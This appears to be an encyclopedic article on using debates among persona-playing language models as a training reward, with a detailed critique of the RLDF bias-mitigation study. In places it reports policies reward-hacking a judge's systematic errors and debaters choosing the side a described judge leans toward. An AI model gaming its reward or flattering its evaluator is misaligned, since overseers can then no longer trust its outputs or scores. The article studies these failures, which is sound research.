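# Multi-agent debate among model personas as a reward signal for training language models

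## What AI feedback is and where a debate enters it

In multi-agent debate as a training method, several copies of a language model, each assigned a persona, argue about a question, and some output of the argument determines which responses training makes more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the reward comes from a model's judgement instead of human raters'. The method draws on two lines of research that use the word "debate" for rather different things. One studies how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, and the other studies how to get better answers from existing models.

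*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the underlying difficulty with the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Someone who sees only the answer "Alaska" cannot tell whether a better answer exists. There is no answer key, and a bad suggestion may have a flaw that the traveller has forgotten about.

### How feedback trains a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large body of writing, which produces fluent text but not necessarily useful answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has only been pretrained. The model continues a sentence about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then moves on to gambling legislation and the Gregorian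 calendar.

Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, a rule for choosing actions. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025), the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, so a response is a sequence of actions. The reward is a number assigned to the response. Where a program can check the response against a known correct answer (the ground truth), as in much of mathematics, the result of the check can serve as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Responses about holidays usually can't be checked this way, so a person or a model has to judge them.

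The usual raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, one marked better than the other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used comparisons by human labellers to fine-tune GPT-3. A second model, the reward model, then learns from many such pairs to give any response a numerical score. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs*, whose pairs come from a debate between personas, use the standard loss for this step:

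$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, y_{\text{good}}) - R(x, y_{\text{bad}})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $R$ is the score, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the better response wins. If the reward model scores both responses equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If it scores the better response 2 points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a single score of 7 has no meaning on its own.

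The policy then trains to raise its score, with a brake:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward is, in Lambert's account, at best a proxy for what people want. A reward model is trained on a limited range of text, and its scores are least reliable on responses unlike any in that range. Srivastava and Aggarwal note that the penalty keeps the policy from degenerating into gibberish that scores well only because of a flaw in the reward.

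Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of three algorithms that recur in the literature on debate training. It compares each response's reward with the reward expected for that prompt, which a second network usually estimates. It then makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse ones less likely. Its distinguishing feature is a limit on the size of each step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) sets this limit by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability to a narrow band around 1. With a band of 20 per cent, once an update has made a token in a good response 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective.

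Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network to save computation. The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the group's own scores provide the expectation. If four holiday suggestions score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the average is 4, and the update favours the last and discourages the first. (Papers on these algorithms often call the second network a "critic". It has nothing to do with the critic in a debate.)

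Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on preference pairs with neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) puts forward as its main selling point. The trick is algebraic. The penalised objective above has an exact solution: the best policy is the starting model with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescaled. Solving that equation for $R$ expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels when one compares two responses. Putting the result into the ranking loss gives

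$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{good}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{good}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{bad}})}\right)$$

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the method still limits how far training moves the model from its starting point, implicitly, by comparing it with the starting model.

### One AI judge

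The labels in this process don't have to come from people. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, replaced some of the human labels, and its procedure remains the reference point for RLAIF. The procedure has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt that people wrote to provoke harmful advice, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the rewritten answers.

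AI feedback in the strict sense begins in the second stage. The model from the first stage generates two responses to a prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two responses labelled A and B, and a principle for choosing between them, such as preferring the less harmful one. The probabilities it assigns to "A" and "B" become the label for the pair. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They collected 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons on harmlessness and mixed them with 135,296 human-labelled comparisons on helpfulness. The remaining steps are standard, with a reward model (they call it a preference model) followed by reinforcement learning.

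Crowdworkers judged the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained with human feedback on both qualities. The method is also easy to adapt to a new objective, which requires a new sentence in the list of principles. Human-feedback training would require new labels, and it typically needs tens of thousands of them. For long tasks, AI feedback may be the only option. Brown-Cohen and Kenton observe in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, that a single attempt at a task by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, which no human can judge quickly.

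The judge is the weak point. When Bai and colleagues had the feedback model reason in writing before choosing between responses, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 and lost their calibration. They had to clamp the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent, because the policy otherwise learned to give more extreme responses. Too much training also produced policies that were overly harsh, or that attached stock reassurance ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most answers to provocative prompts. Presumably the policy learned to add reassurance because the reward model scored it well.

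*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper that the blog post accompanies, describes how a policy in training learns to exploit a judge's systematic errors, which is known as reward hacking. Asking the same judge several times and averaging the results reduces random error but does not correct a fixed preference. A judge that favours beaches, for example, will choose Bali every time. A judge that sees only the response "Bali" also cannot take into account that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, unless something in the procedure brings it up.

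### Two procedures called debate

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge, in their proposal a human, reads the exchange and decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, and each debater trains to maximise its own chance of winning. In an example about where to go on vacation, one debater answers "Alaska" and the other "Bali". Bali is ahead at first because it sounds warmer. The first debater replies that the passport will not arrive in time, and the second that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

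The judge sees only one line of argument about Alaska and Bali, not every consideration. This is enough if training has made both debaters so strong that each uses the best argument available from the start. A debater that switches its answer to Hawaii midway concedes and loses. The proposal depends on an explicit assumption by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge with limited computing power can handle the class of problems called NP by checking answers directly, and can handle the much larger class PSPACE by judging a debate between two perfect debaters.

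In their more modest experiment, debaters revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only a few of them. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. Because the debaters could not reveal false pixels, the result is weak evidence about debates in ordinary language, where debaters can make false claims.

The second tradition is cooperative. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), several copies of a model answered a question independently. Each copy then read the others' answers, was told to use them as additional advice, and gave an updated answer. This repeated for a set number of rounds. The result is the consensus answer, the one most copies hold at the end, and no judge picks a winner. On our traveller's question, three copies might start with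 Alaska, Bali and Hawaii and finish on Alaska.

Three copies of a GPT-3.5 model debating for two rounds reached 81.8 per cent accuracy on arithmetic, compared with 67.0 for a single copy. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 77.0 to 85.0 per cent. A majority vote without discussion already reached 81.0 per cent on the grade-school problems, and with one hundred problems per test the margins of error overlap, so the benefit of discussion is clear for arithmetic but doubtful for grade-school mathematics. Du and colleagues also report that the copies tended to agree with each other, and sometimes converged on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. This matters a great deal for a training signal, because consensus alone does not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

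Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 141 studies in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* and found that debate still had no widely accepted definition. Some definitions require a consensus, some explicitly do not, and some require a judge. Their own criteria exclude one-directional feedback without actual discussion. On a strict reading, this would rule out what Kenton and colleagues call debate in their main experiment, where one debater answers, another criticises once and a judge decides.

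### Personas, roles and the moment of the debate

"Persona" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean an identity or a functional role. An identity persona is the kind of person the prompt tells the model to be. Cheng and colleagues, for instance, have debaters aged 20, 40 and 60 discuss the same topic. A functional role is a job in the debate. The generator proposes an answer, the critic argues against it, and the judge scores statements or decides the outcome. Motger and colleagues make much the same distinction, but their "persona" also covers a stance, such as an instruction to defend one side.

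Persona and role affect a debate differently. A 60-year-old persona may bring up the long flight to Bali, which a 20-year-old persona would not, while a critic has to find something wrong with Bali whatever its persona. A debate can use either without the other. Kenton and colleagues, for example, prompt a single policy to act as both generator and critic and give it no identity. Just over half of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues counted specify no persona beyond the task prompt.

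Designs also differ in when the debate takes place. Du and colleagues run theirs when the model answers, so every question requires several responses over several rounds, and the model itself doesn't change. A debate used for training changes the model and can stop once training ends. Irving and colleagues noted that at test time a debater can just state its answer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the generator's first response after training, and drop the critic and any later turns. The traveller would get "Alaska", with reasons, from a single model using the usual amount of computation.

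### Where the training signal comes from

A debate about the holiday produces a good deal of text, and a training signal can come from four places in it.

- **Scored statements.** A judge gives each debater's statement a number. If the 40-year-old persona remarks that people over 60 should stick to cruises, and the 20-year-old persona recommends Alaska for its mild summer, a judge looking for age bias marks the cruise remark as worse, and the two statements form a preference pair for a reward model.
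- **The agreed answer.** Three debaters converge on Alaska, and the policy learns to imitate that answer directly. Du and colleagues suggested this use of their debates as a way for a model to improve itself, but did not try it in that paper.
- **Corrections and turns.** A debater answers "Bali", reads the objection about the passport and changes its answer. The answers before and after form a preference pair, which suits DPO, and the objection that brought about the change can itself become a training example. The critique-and-rewrite stage of Constitutional AI is a forerunner with only one model.
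- **The verdict on an answer.** The generator proposes Alaska, the critic argues against it, and the judge's decision becomes the reward for the proposal, without a reward model in between. Kenton and colleagues train in this way, on mathematics problems.

The choice affects when the debates have to run. Statements, agreed answers and corrections can come from debates run and stored before training, but using a verdict directly as reward requires a new debate for every response the policy writes during training.

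## Training a reward model on statements scored in a persona debate

Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback (RLDF), which Cheng and colleagues developed in 2024, is a complete example of training on scored statements. It aims to reduce social bias, meaning stereotyped claims about groups of people, without paying anyone to label examples. The four models they trained have six or seven billion parameters and date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The procedure is still worth studying because its steps are simple and the published samples show where they can go wrong.

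### Running the debate

Cheng and colleagues start from a list of topics, such as gardening, baseball, body image or the legal age of adulthood. For each topic, one language model plays three identity personas and a judge, labelled in the prompt as "Fair judgment without any discrimination or bias". For age bias, the personas are aged 20, 40 and 60. For nationality, they are Asian, Western and African; for profession, healthcare, legal and technical workers; for institution, company, government and non-profit; and for beauty, attractive, average and unattractive.

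The prompt tells each persona to speak from its label's position, give both positive and negative reasons, and try to win the others over while keeping its own view. These instructions come close to asking for stereotypes. One sample statement in the prompt, for a 20-year-old talking about baseball, describes young players as lacking seasoned judgement and liable to falter under pressure. Such statements are useful for a method that needs examples of bias, but because the prompt solicits them, they may differ from the biases the same model shows when a user asks an ordinary question.

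At the end of each round, the judge scores each statement for stereotyping, from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme), and ranks the three statements. The personas then speak again, instructed to get a lower score than before. The standard run has five rounds, which produce 15 scored statements per topic.

Cheng and colleagues print a round on gardening in which GPT-3.5-turbo plays all three personas and the judge. The 60-year-old persona praises gardening as exercise and a remedy for loneliness but warns of strain on the back and joints, and scores 3. The 40-year-old persona weighs gardening against a career, children and retirement savings, and scores 2. The 20-year-old persona mentions climate activism and the difficulty of keeping a garden when moving often, and scores 1. The judge attributes the 3 to familiar health worries about old age, which it considers valid and well balanced by the benefits.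 The distinctions between these scores are fine, and a reader could reasonably object that a bad back at 60 is an ordinary fact about ageing and that the statement deserves no more than a 1.

### From scores to preference pairs

Cheng and colleagues count a statement as high-bias if its score is above 3 and as low-bias otherwise. They form each preference pair from one high-bias and one low-bias statement, and mark the low-bias one as better.

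The gardening round therefore contains no pair, because all three statements fall on the low side of the threshold. A fixed threshold discards some of the information in the judge's scores. It treats scores of 3 and 1 as equal, and it separates 4 from 3 just as it separates 9 from 0. If the judge's scores vary by a point between readings, as they may well on such a loose scale, many statements near the threshold will be misclassified. A stricter design could keep only pairs whose scores differ by several points, but it would need more debates to produce each pair.

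The printed sample pair is about the legal age of adulthood. The low-bias statement argues that it should stay at 18 because a higher age could limit young adults' opportunities. The high-bias statement argues that it should be 21 because people have more education and experience by then. The high-bias statement opens with "As a 40-year-old individual", while the low-bias one names no persona.

So the two texts differ in at least three ways: the bias that the judge found, the policy they recommend and whether the speaker announces an age. The reward model receives only the texts and a label for which is better, and nothing in that input marks the bias as the difference that matters. The disagreement about 18 or 21 should average out over thousands of topics, but the announcement of an age would not if the judge tends to score statements that dwell on the persona's age as biased. The reward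 model could then do well on its training pairs by penalising mentions of the speaker's age instead of bias.

This concern is an inference from the design, and two printed samples are too few to show how common the pattern is, but the second sample does fit it. Cheng and colleagues show a statement about responsibility from before and after training. The earlier version begins "As a 60-year-old individual", and the later one drops the persona and is worded generally. Bias is hard to find in the earlier version, which already includes praise for younger people's contributions. Anyone repeating the procedure could easily test for the problem by counting persona openings in the two classes, or by deleting them from every statement before training.

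### Fine-tuning, reward model and PPO

Training has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to imitate the low-bias statements token by token. Presumably this comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces occasionally. Fine-tuning makes the policy produce low-bias responses more often.

The second stage trains the reward model on at least 5,000 pairs using the ranking loss introduced earlier, $-\log \sigma(R_{\text{low}} - R_{\text{high}})$, with the low-bias statement as the better response.

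Suppose the reward model currently gives 1.2 to the low-bias statement in the pair on adulthood and 0.4 to the high-bias one. These scores are on the reward model's own scale, not the judge's scale of 0 to 10. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the model gives the right order a probability of about 69 per cent. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the probability of the right order would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17.

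Training weights each pair by the probability that the reward model still assigns to the order opposite the label. In the example this weight is 0.31. It would be 0.69 if the scores were reversed, and about 0.05 if the gap grew to 3. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks against the label or can barely separate. This is efficient if the labels are right. But if the judge has mislabelled a pair, that pair has more influence than a correctly labelled one of similar difficulty, because the reward model disagrees with the label and the loss keeps moving the model toward it.

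The trained reward model scores one response at a time, without personas, opposing statements or a judge. The debate affects its scores only through which response in each training pair was ranked higher.

In the third stage the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy. The clipped objective of PPO, written out, is

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

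where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of token $t$ divided by its old probability, $A_t$ is the advantage, meaning how much better the result was than expected, and $\epsilon$ is the width of the permitted band. Take a response that scores 1.2 where the expected score was 0.4, and for simplicity give each of its tokens the whole advantage of 0.8. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, raising a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.11 makes $\rho_t$ equal to 1.1 and the term equal to 0.88. At a probability of 0.12 the term reaches 0.96, and it stays there however much further the probability rises. For a response that falls short by 0.8, the limit works in the other direction, and the objective offers no benefit from pushing the token below 0.08.

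Cheng and colleagues run the procedure in two modes. In self-reflection mode, the model they want to improve plays both the personas and the judge. In teacher-student mode, a stronger model, GPT-3.5-turbo in the main experiments, conducts the debates, and the weaker one trains on the result. A seven-billion-parameter model that imitates text GPT-3.5 wrote and then trains on GPT-3.5's scores would probably pick up some of the stronger model's habits even if no persona had ever replied to another.

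### Results

The first test is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which has 58,492 multiple-choice questions. In *Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a grandson and a grandfather try to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and the model must say who was not comfortable using the phone. The right answer is that one can't tell, and choosing the grandfather reveals a stereotype. A second version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, which makes him the right answer. Half of the questions are ambiguous like the first version and half supply the missing fact, so a model that always declined to answer would get only the ambiguous half right.

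On BBQ as a whole, RLDF beat RLAIF with a single judge by 3.3 to 4.8 points across the four models Cheng and colleagues trained. It beat supervised fine-tuning by only 0.5 to 2.1 points. This smaller lead is more informative because RLDF itself begins with supervised fine-tuning. If the comparison model imitated similar text, then the expensive and easy-to-get-wrong parts of the procedure (the preference pairs, the reward model and PPO) together added at most 2.1 points, and only 0.5 on one model.

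For the second test, Cheng and colleagues wrote their own questions requiring free-text answers and scored the answers for bias, where lower is better. The table shows the average across five kinds of bias, weighted equally. FairThinking, included as a comparison, uses only prompting and does not change the model.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | RLAIF | FairThinking | RLDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
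| Qwen1.5-7B | 63.6 | 56.9 | 55.4 | 54.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 60.9 | 57.8 | 55.8 | 55.0 | 52.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 64.1 | 59.9 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 54.7 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 65.3 | 61.5 | 59.6 | 58.8 | 56.6 |

RLDF has the lowest score throughout, 8 to 12 points below the untrained model and about 3 below RLAIF. Supervised fine-tuning is the weakest of the four remedies here, although on BBQ it came closer to RLDF than RLAIF did. Changing the prompt achieves most of the same improvement, and RLDF beats it by only a little over 2 points. That is a small gain for 5,000 debates and three stages of training, although the trained model needs no special prompt afterwards.

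BBQ deserves more weight than the bias scores. Its questions have correct answers, so it needs no judge. They are also multiple-choice and quite unlike the debate statements used in training, so a gain on BBQ suggests a more general change in the model. The bias scores come from GPT-3.5, which was also the teacher, and a student of GPT-3.5 can score well by writing the kind of text GPT-3.5 rates highly. GPT-3.5 is also not an especially reliable judge of stereotypes. When Chen and colleagues gave it 880 BBQ questions, it answered about 76 per cent of them correctly.

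A bias score can miss the loss of useful information, as one of the printed answers shows. Asked whether language immersion programmes should have age limits, the original Llama2-7B writes that young learners absorb languages quickly, while older adults may struggle with "cognitive decline and fixed language patterns". After RLDF, the model writes that age should not limit anyone and that people of all ages have unique abilities. The new answer drops the stereotype, but it also drops any account of how age affects language learning, which a person designing such a programme might want to know. A judge that looks only for bias will rate both changes equally well.

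Cheng and colleagues also had five human labellers rate communication, roughly how fluent and clear the answers were. RLDF scored higher than RLAIF for all four models in all five categories, so at least the policy had not reduced its bias by becoming incoherent. The labellers were computer science students aged 20 to 25. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible source of bias, and it is a particular drawback when the subject is prejudice about age.

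### Roles, rounds and the amount of data

Cheng and colleagues varied three settings separately. They tried two to five personas, and three worked best. They tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 rounds and chose five, because bias kept falling up to that point and further rounds took more time without a significant improvement. They also tried 1,000 to 10,000 debates, and 5,000 gave the best results. The same three values worked best for every kind of bias.

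The paper attributes the effect of extra personas to the viewpoints they add, which would explain why three beat two but not why three beat five. A simpler possibility is that three personas cover the paper's categories (young, middle-aged and old, for instance), so a fourth or fifth adds little. The decline beyond 5,000 debates is also odd, since more pairs of the same quality should not make a reward model worse. Perhaps the later topics were poorer, or the policy trained too long against an imperfect reward.

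The comparison of different numbers of rounds is the most direct evidence on whether debate helps. In the printed first round, none of the three personas responds to the others, so one round is little more than three separate statements with scores. The improvement between one round and five is weak evidence that interaction helps, because extra rounds also produce more statements per topic and show the personas the judge's scores with an instruction to lower them. A model that revised its own statements alone, given the same scores, might have improved just as much.

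### Inconsistencies in the published figures

The latest version of the paper, from August 2024, has several numerical problems that affect how much one can conclude from it. Some are small. For example, Cheng and colleagues write that the nationality bias of Qwen1.5-7B fell from 0.6408 to 0.5395, "a reduction of approximately 9%", but the difference is 10 percentage points, or 16 per cent of the original score.

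The self-reflection figures are a larger problem because most of them match other reported scores. Cheng and colleagues report them separately from the comparison with other methods, which uses RLDF figures from teacher-student mode. For Baichuan2-7B, the self-reflection scores equal the RLAIF scores in all five categories, to four decimal places and including the margins of error. For ChatGLM3-6B, they equal the scores for chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers, in all five categories. For Qwen1.5-7B, three of the five equal the scores of the untrained model.

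| Baichuan2-7B, bias score | Age | Nationality | Institution | Beauty | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | 0.6611 | 0.6263 | 0.6698 | 0.6011 | 0.6411 |
| RLDF, self-reflection | 0.6611 | 0.6263 | 0.6698 | 0.6011 | 0.6411 |
| RLDF, teacher-student | 0.5933 | 0.5831 | 0.5922 | 0.5322 | 0.5833 |

Separate training runs would not produce results identical to this precision by chance. The most likely explanation is a mistake in assembling the tables, and we cannot tell from the figures alone which entries are correct. The paper therefore contains no dependable bias scores for self-reflection, the mode in which a model improves through debates with itself. Taken at face value, the scores would make self-reflection no better than RLAIF on one model and no better than ordinary prompting on another.

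The supervised fine-tuning results for ChatGLM3-6B and Baichuan2-7B contain a similar coincidence. In every category, the score for logical soundness (higher is better) is the same as the score for bias (lower is better), so the position of supervised fine-tuning in the table of averages above is uncertain for those two models.

The RLAIF baseline also differs between two tables of bias scores. For age bias in Qwen1.5-7B, it is 67.7 out of 100 in the first table and 58.9 in the second, while the scores for the untrained model and RLDF each change by less than 2 points between the tables. RLDF's lead over RLAIF is therefore 10.9 points in the first table and 3.2 in the second. The averages above use the second table, which is less favourable to RLDF and puts its lead closer to the one on BBQ.

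Finally, the instructions for the human labellers give 1 to 3 points to answers with significant bias and 7 to 9 to answers with little or none, while the debate judge and the result tables use higher scores for more bias. Cheng and colleagues may have reversed the human scores before using them. The labellers agreed with each other reasonably well (Fleiss' kappa was between 0.67 and 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but that would not prevent errors if their scores were used without being reversed.

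The exact margins are therefore weak evidence, but none of this shows that RLDF fails. Training on GPT-3.5's debate data still made four small models look less biased, both on a benchmark with an answer key and in GPT-3.5's judgment.

### What the debate itself contributes

Even with perfect tables, the experiment could not isolate the effect of the debate. RLDF combines persona prompts, exchanges between personas, numerical scores, imitation of low-bias text and usually a stronger teacher. Any of these could cause a lower bias score, and the comparison with RLAIF does not separate the effects of several of them.

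The experiment lacks a control without debate. In that control, the same model would write statements on the same topics without seeing any other statement, and the same judge would score them from 0 to 10. The split at 3, the number of pairs and all three training stages would stay the same. If a policy trained this way did as well as RLDF, the debate would just be a complicated way to collect scored text. A second control could keep the exchanges but remove the personas, which would also show whether the reward model had been reacting to persona openings.

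Cheng and colleagues provide partial evidence about the teacher by repeating the training with GPT-4, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B conducting the debates. For Qwen1.5-7B, the average bias score (lower is better) was 49.4 with GPT-4 as teacher, 52.0 with GPT-3.5, 52.4 with Mistral-7B and 52.9 with Llama3-8B. (The heading of this comparison names a different measure, but the GPT-3.5 figures match the bias scores exactly.) Two small open models did nearly as well as GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5 also did the scoring here, a bias toward its own students explains little of the result, since it scored Mistral-7B's students almost as well. The overlap of teacher and evaluator would then be less damaging than it first appears, though models trained on similar text may still favor similar phrases.

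Chen and colleagues ran the control without personas, but they used debate only to answer questions, not to train a model. In their method, a model answers as two contrasting personas and a neutral one, revises each answer after seeing the others, and then combines them with no persona active. Llama-3.1-8B answered 75.0 per cent of BBQ correctly with an ordinary prompt, 83.2 per cent with a debate among copies that had no personas, and 89.1 per cent with the full method. These results suggest that debate and personas both help, and that debate alone accounts for more than half of the improvement. The full method also differs from the debate without personas in its final step, so the last 6 points can't be attributed to personas alone.

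The advantage was much smaller in a stronger model. Llama-3.1-70B scored 89.3 per cent with an ordinary prompt and 92.8 with the full method. A majority vote over several independent answers reached 92.7. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the vote and their method, although their method's remaining errors were less skewed towards stereotypes. Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion model raised the score by 14 points without any debate, several times RLDF's lead over RLAIF. Training gains on seven-billion-parameter models from 2023 may therefore not reappear in a current system.

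Debate may also make bias worse. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that the bias of model judges rose sharply after the first round of debate, and Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found that interaction can amplify the biases of single models. RLDF is partly protected because its judge scores individual statements and the personas never have to agree. But the personas and the judge are the same underlying model, so a stereotype that the model doesn't recognise as one will enter the low-bias class in every round, and the policy will learn to imitate it.

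### Later methods

Cheng and colleagues presented RLDF at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on pluralistic alignment, the problem of fitting models to people whose values differ. There appears to be no published replication, and later work has changed the method considerably.

In *Stimulate the Critical Thinking of LLMs via Debiasing Discussion*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues address a different bias, which is that models tend to give way to their user's view. They have several models discuss a question from different stances, with each stance given an equal part, and use the discussions for supervised fine-tuning. They then apply reinforcement learning with a reward based on whether the discussion is correct. This fixes a weakness of RLDF, whose reward ignores truth and so favors a false statement without stereotypes over a true one that the judge marks down.

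*Learning to Negotiate* (2026) is closer in its use of personas. It uses 50 personas in 25 opposing pairs, each pair representing a conflict of values. For each training prompt, the procedure draws one pair. The policy takes one side, a frozen copy of it takes the other, and the two negotiate until they agree on a joint answer or fail. A judge scores the joint answer, and a failed negotiation gets zero. The policy negotiates several times on each prompt, and GRPO then updates it on the text of these dialogues.

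This removes the two steps that cause RLDF the most trouble, the threshold and the reward model trained on stored statements. The policy is trained on the judge's full range of scores, and no intermediate model can wrongly score a persona's opening words as bias. But the negotiation and the judge have to run throughout training, and any weakness in the judge affects the policy directly. Scoring failure as zero also creates an incentive, absent in RLDF, for the policy to concede quickly, since even a poor compromise scores at least as well as a principled refusal.

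## Choosing the personas, the models and the number of rounds

RLDF ran five-round debates in which a single model played three personas that differed in one respect, such as age. There is little evidence to guide the choice of personas, models or number of rounds. In their review, Motger and colleagues found that researchers who use diverse personas usually write them by hand for one system and rarely test the effect of diversity on its own, so it is hard to say which kinds of diversity help. The review also gives the same figure, 53.6 per cent, for designs with no persona beyond the task prompt and for designs in which at least two participants have different personas. These groups should not overlap, but the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent, perhaps because a role such as critic counts as a persona in one tally and not in the other.

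Nearly all of this work also concerns debates used to answer questions. Only three of the 151 designs used debates to change a model's parameters. Most findings on personas and rounds therefore describe what a debate produces, and readers have to infer what a policy would learn from it.

### Identity personas and functional roles

Identity personas add viewpoints, so they should help most when a question has no single right answer. A functional role such as critic is useful wherever answers can contain errors. Published designs roughly follow this division. Motger and colleagues report that mathematical tasks often use identical debaters, while medical and subjective tasks benefit from differing personas. They also cite Liu and others, who found that distinct personas alone may not make debaters think differently and therefore gave each debater its own reasoning strategy as well.

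An identity persona has one of its larger measured effects when it is given to the judge. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides of claims about COVID-19 for three rounds, with reference sources to cite. Experts had checked the labels of all 121 claims against scientific papers. The human judges were 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views on the pandemic, and their accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent before the debates to 70.1 per cent after them.

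GPT-4o judging without a persona did about as well, at 69.8 per cent. Rahman and colleagues then gave it personas based on the human participants' age, gender, education, politics and COVID beliefs. Accuracy rose to 77.3 per cent, and to 78.5 per cent when the debaters also knew the judge's persona.

The comparison of 78.5 with 70.1 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the humans were laypeople whom the study had selected for their prior beliefs. The judge with a persona was still 7.5 to 8.7 points more accurate than the same model without one, which is the more useful comparison. The reason is unclear. The personas did not make the judge decide more like the people they described. After a debate, the judge agreed with the human verdicts 66.1 per cent of the time with a persona and 67.9 per cent without one. So a persona may be worth trying on a judge, but a judge playing a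 vaccine sceptic should not count as a stand-in for sceptics. It would help to know whether an irrelevant persona of the same length, such as a description of someone's taste in food, also raises accuracy.

### Assigned and free stances

The designer can assign each debater a side or let it choose. Assigning sides guarantees that a debater argues for each answer. Motger and colleagues consider it a better-developed way to control a debate than personality traits such as stubbornness, though it can force a conflict where the question has none. Debaters that choose their own sides avoid this problem and can defend the answers they would have given anyway.

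Debaters may choose the side they expect the judge to like. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) asked four models 300 moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its own view. They kept the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same when the question was reworded. Before a debate, they let a model pick its side after reading a description of a judge who leaned against the model's own view. The models often switched to the described judge's view, but abandoned their own view much less often when there was no description. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was instructed to be objective.

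This is a reason to hide the judge's persona from the debaters. Revealing it added only 1.2 points of accuracy in the COVID study, and during training it would give the policy a chance to learn to flatter the judge.

Carro and colleagues also made the models argue against their own views. All four were less persuasive when they did, as measured by Elo ratings, which estimate a debater's strength from wins and losses. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments that the same model had written for the two sides, it preferred the ones against the model's own view. It rated them as clearer and more relevant, with more evidence and more attacks on the opponent. The paper suggests this may be because lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate text. This happens in people, but the paper leaves open whether it also happens in language models.

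Both findings could simply reflect opinions that the judge and the debaters share, as models with similar training might. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a given question 84.5 per cent of the time, largely regardless of who was arguing. If the judge and the debaters tend to agree, a debater defending its own view is usually defending the judge's view too, and so wins more often. A debater on the unpopular side would have more to rebut, so its arguments would contain more evidence and more attacks.

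Preference pairs built from debate wins would favour text that agrees with the model's existing opinions, while pairs built from ratings of argument quality would favour text that disagrees with them. For a subjective question, it therefore makes sense to assign the sides, repeat the debate with the sides swapped, and discard any result that depends only on which side a debater had.

### One base model or several

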